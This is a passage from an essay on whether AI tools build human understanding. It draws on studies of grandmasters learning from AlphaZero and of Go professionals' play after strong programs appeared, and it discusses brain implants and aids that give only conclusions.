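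These percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the smallest gain a single puzzle. With only four players, and nobody who took both tests without the teaching, easier puzzles or practice could explain some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which the learning failed. A puzzle counted as solved when the player found the move AlphaZero would choose, so the scores measure agreement with the program.

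Still, the later puzzles were new, so the players couldn't have solved them by remembering the earlier ones. Applying an idea to a similar case is one of the abilities Hills associates with understanding. The grandmasters' comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, although people's reports of their own understanding are not always reliable. If the results hold up, the players learned to use for themselves some of what was hidden in an opaque network.

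AlphaZero gave the grandmasters no reasons for its moves, but the researchers had selected and grouped the examples so that each set illustrated one idea. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world. A beginner who saw the queen retreat would probably learn only that it was a good move in that position.

### Go before and after strong programs

Professional Go players have provided evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a move AlphaGo made in the second game, which the program estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Strong Go programs became available to the public the next year.

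Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking up to the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, another program stronger than any human, to estimate a player's chance of winning after her move and after the best move available. A move's quality score is 100% minus the difference between the two estimates. A move that left a player with a 52% chance when the best move would have given her 55% scored 97%.

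Quality changed little in the 66 years before 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the novel move in each game, the first to produce a sequence not found in the records. After strong programs arrived, novel moves came earlier in the game and improved more.

| | Change in quality after strong programs | Gap between novel and other moves before | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
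| Novel moves | About 1.1 points better | 0.6 points worse | 0.1 points worse |
| Other moves | About 0.6 points better | | |

These are average gains on a single move, and a player makes about thirty of the first sixty.

Several tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that the players did more than memorize the programs' moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. So did moves made after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also gave better replies when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line, where a memorized sequence would not have helped. When the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the records, as if people could have seen them before 2016, the rise in human novelty hardly changed.

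Copying probably explains part of the improvement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy its solutions and pass them on. But a player who had only copied the program would have had no move to copy in an unfamiliar position.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't by itself show that the programs caused the change, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty produced the better moves. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise. The review also reports an analysis in which the quality of play rose by about two percentage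 points in less than two years after a free program appeared, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

Go programs recommend moves without explanations, but they offer more than a conclusion because they can evaluate any move, not just the one they prefer. A professional can try the move she would have made, see how much it worsens her position, then change one stone and try again. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, such programs have become ubiquitous in serious study as tools for teaching and reviewing games. The professional is testing variations, as the hydrologist did when she asked about twenty reservoir heights, but the professional knows what to vary. She can often work out the reason for herself, much as the dam engineer can supply the rest of the explanation after hearing the word "seepage".

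The Go studies show that players learned to choose better moves without the program beside them, but did not test whether the players could explain those moves. A player may judge a position very well and be unable to say what is good about it. Grimm would give weight to her skill at responding when the position changes, while Hills would also want an explanation in her own words.

### Taking the AI away

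People can internalize some tools, such as the abacus, and then think better without them (*Cognitive Artifacts*). Experienced abacus users can often calculate by imagining the beads. A pocket calculator gives equally good answers, but using it doesn't make people better at arithmetic.

This suggests testing any kind of augmentation by asking what the person can still explain, predict and judge once the AI is taken away. The table gives the answer for each case so far.

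| Person and aid | Explain why? | Predict a new case? | Judge someone else's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologist given bare answers | No | No | Only from her knowledge of rivers |
| Engelbart's architect | Yes, for his design | Roughly, without the exact times of glare | Yes |
| Designer with the font tool | Only principles she has noticed | Only from those principles | Perhaps better than before |
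| Truetemp | No | No | No |
| Hydrologist with an installed skill that remains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grandmasters taught from AlphaZero | Their comments suggest so | Somewhat better than before | Untested |
| Go professionals who study with programs | Untested | Yes, in unfamiliar positions | Probably, since they choose better moves |

The test measures what a person has gained, so it isn't an objection to using aids. Barbara, the engineer who sketches, can keep her pencil, because nobody doubts that she does the reasoning. The test also doesn't work well for a permanent implant. If the hydrologist's knowledge of soil ran on a chip, taking out the chip would remove that knowledge, just as damaging part of her brain would remove what she knows about rivers. A better test for such an implant is whether she can reason with what it supplies and notice when it conflicts with her other beliefs.

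We can test whether today's AI systems build understanding by seeing how well people perform without them. The students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it and worse once it was gone. By contrast, the Go professionals made better moves in games they had to play themselves.

### Keeping pace by merging

Some people hope that humans will keep up with AI by merging with it. Elon Musk has presented Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded, as a step towards this symbiosis, and has argued that people are held back by how slowly they exchange information with computers. Carter and Nielsen mention neural interfaces as one common vision of the future, and propose instead tools that expand human thought.

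The hydrologist had all several hundred pages of the explanation but lacked the mathematics to follow it, so a faster connection would not have helped her. If an implant put every page into her memory overnight, she could recite any of them to the mayor and still be unable to say whether a lower reservoir would save the section. A faster connection would help only with material she could understand but didn't have time to read.

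The proposal is also ambiguous about what keeping pace means. If it means that a person with an implant gets results as good as an AI's, supplying correct conclusions is enough, but an AI without the person might do equally well. If it means that people can still judge what AI systems propose and reject it for good reasons, conclusions alone would not be enough. An implant would have to increase what people can understand, and no proposed method is known to do this.

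Learning from AI builds people's understanding but doesn't let them catch up with it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has reached a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula for these ratings, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. Professionals have improved by learning from AI but remain far weaker than it. Anyone who proposes that humans keep pace with AI by learning from it should expect a similar result.

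### When only a conclusion is available

Help that supplies only conclusions is defensible when the alternative is no help. The hydrologist's system is right far more often than she is. If the flood is due tonight and the system can predict which section will fail but can't explain why, refusing its answer until she understood it would teach her nothing about sand and would put the people in the towns at risk.

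People also depend on conclusions from their own brains that they can't explain. Someone can recognize a friend across a street without knowing which features she relied on, and we don't tell her to ignore her judgment until she can explain it. If Truetemp learned about his device and found it accurate, he could sensibly use it to decide whether to wear a coat. A person whose memory is failing may need an aid that tells her what to do next far more than one that teaches her to work it out. Some truths may also have no explanation that a person could follow, such as the fact that a certain chess position can be won in hundreds of moves.

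This defence works only when nothing better is available, and that often depends on how somebody built the system. If the hydrologist's system could show her the flow through the sand as easily as it names the section, its designers would have forced her to choose between a bare answer and no answer. The defence is also stronger for tonight's warning than for a career of warnings, because she has time between floods to learn about soil.
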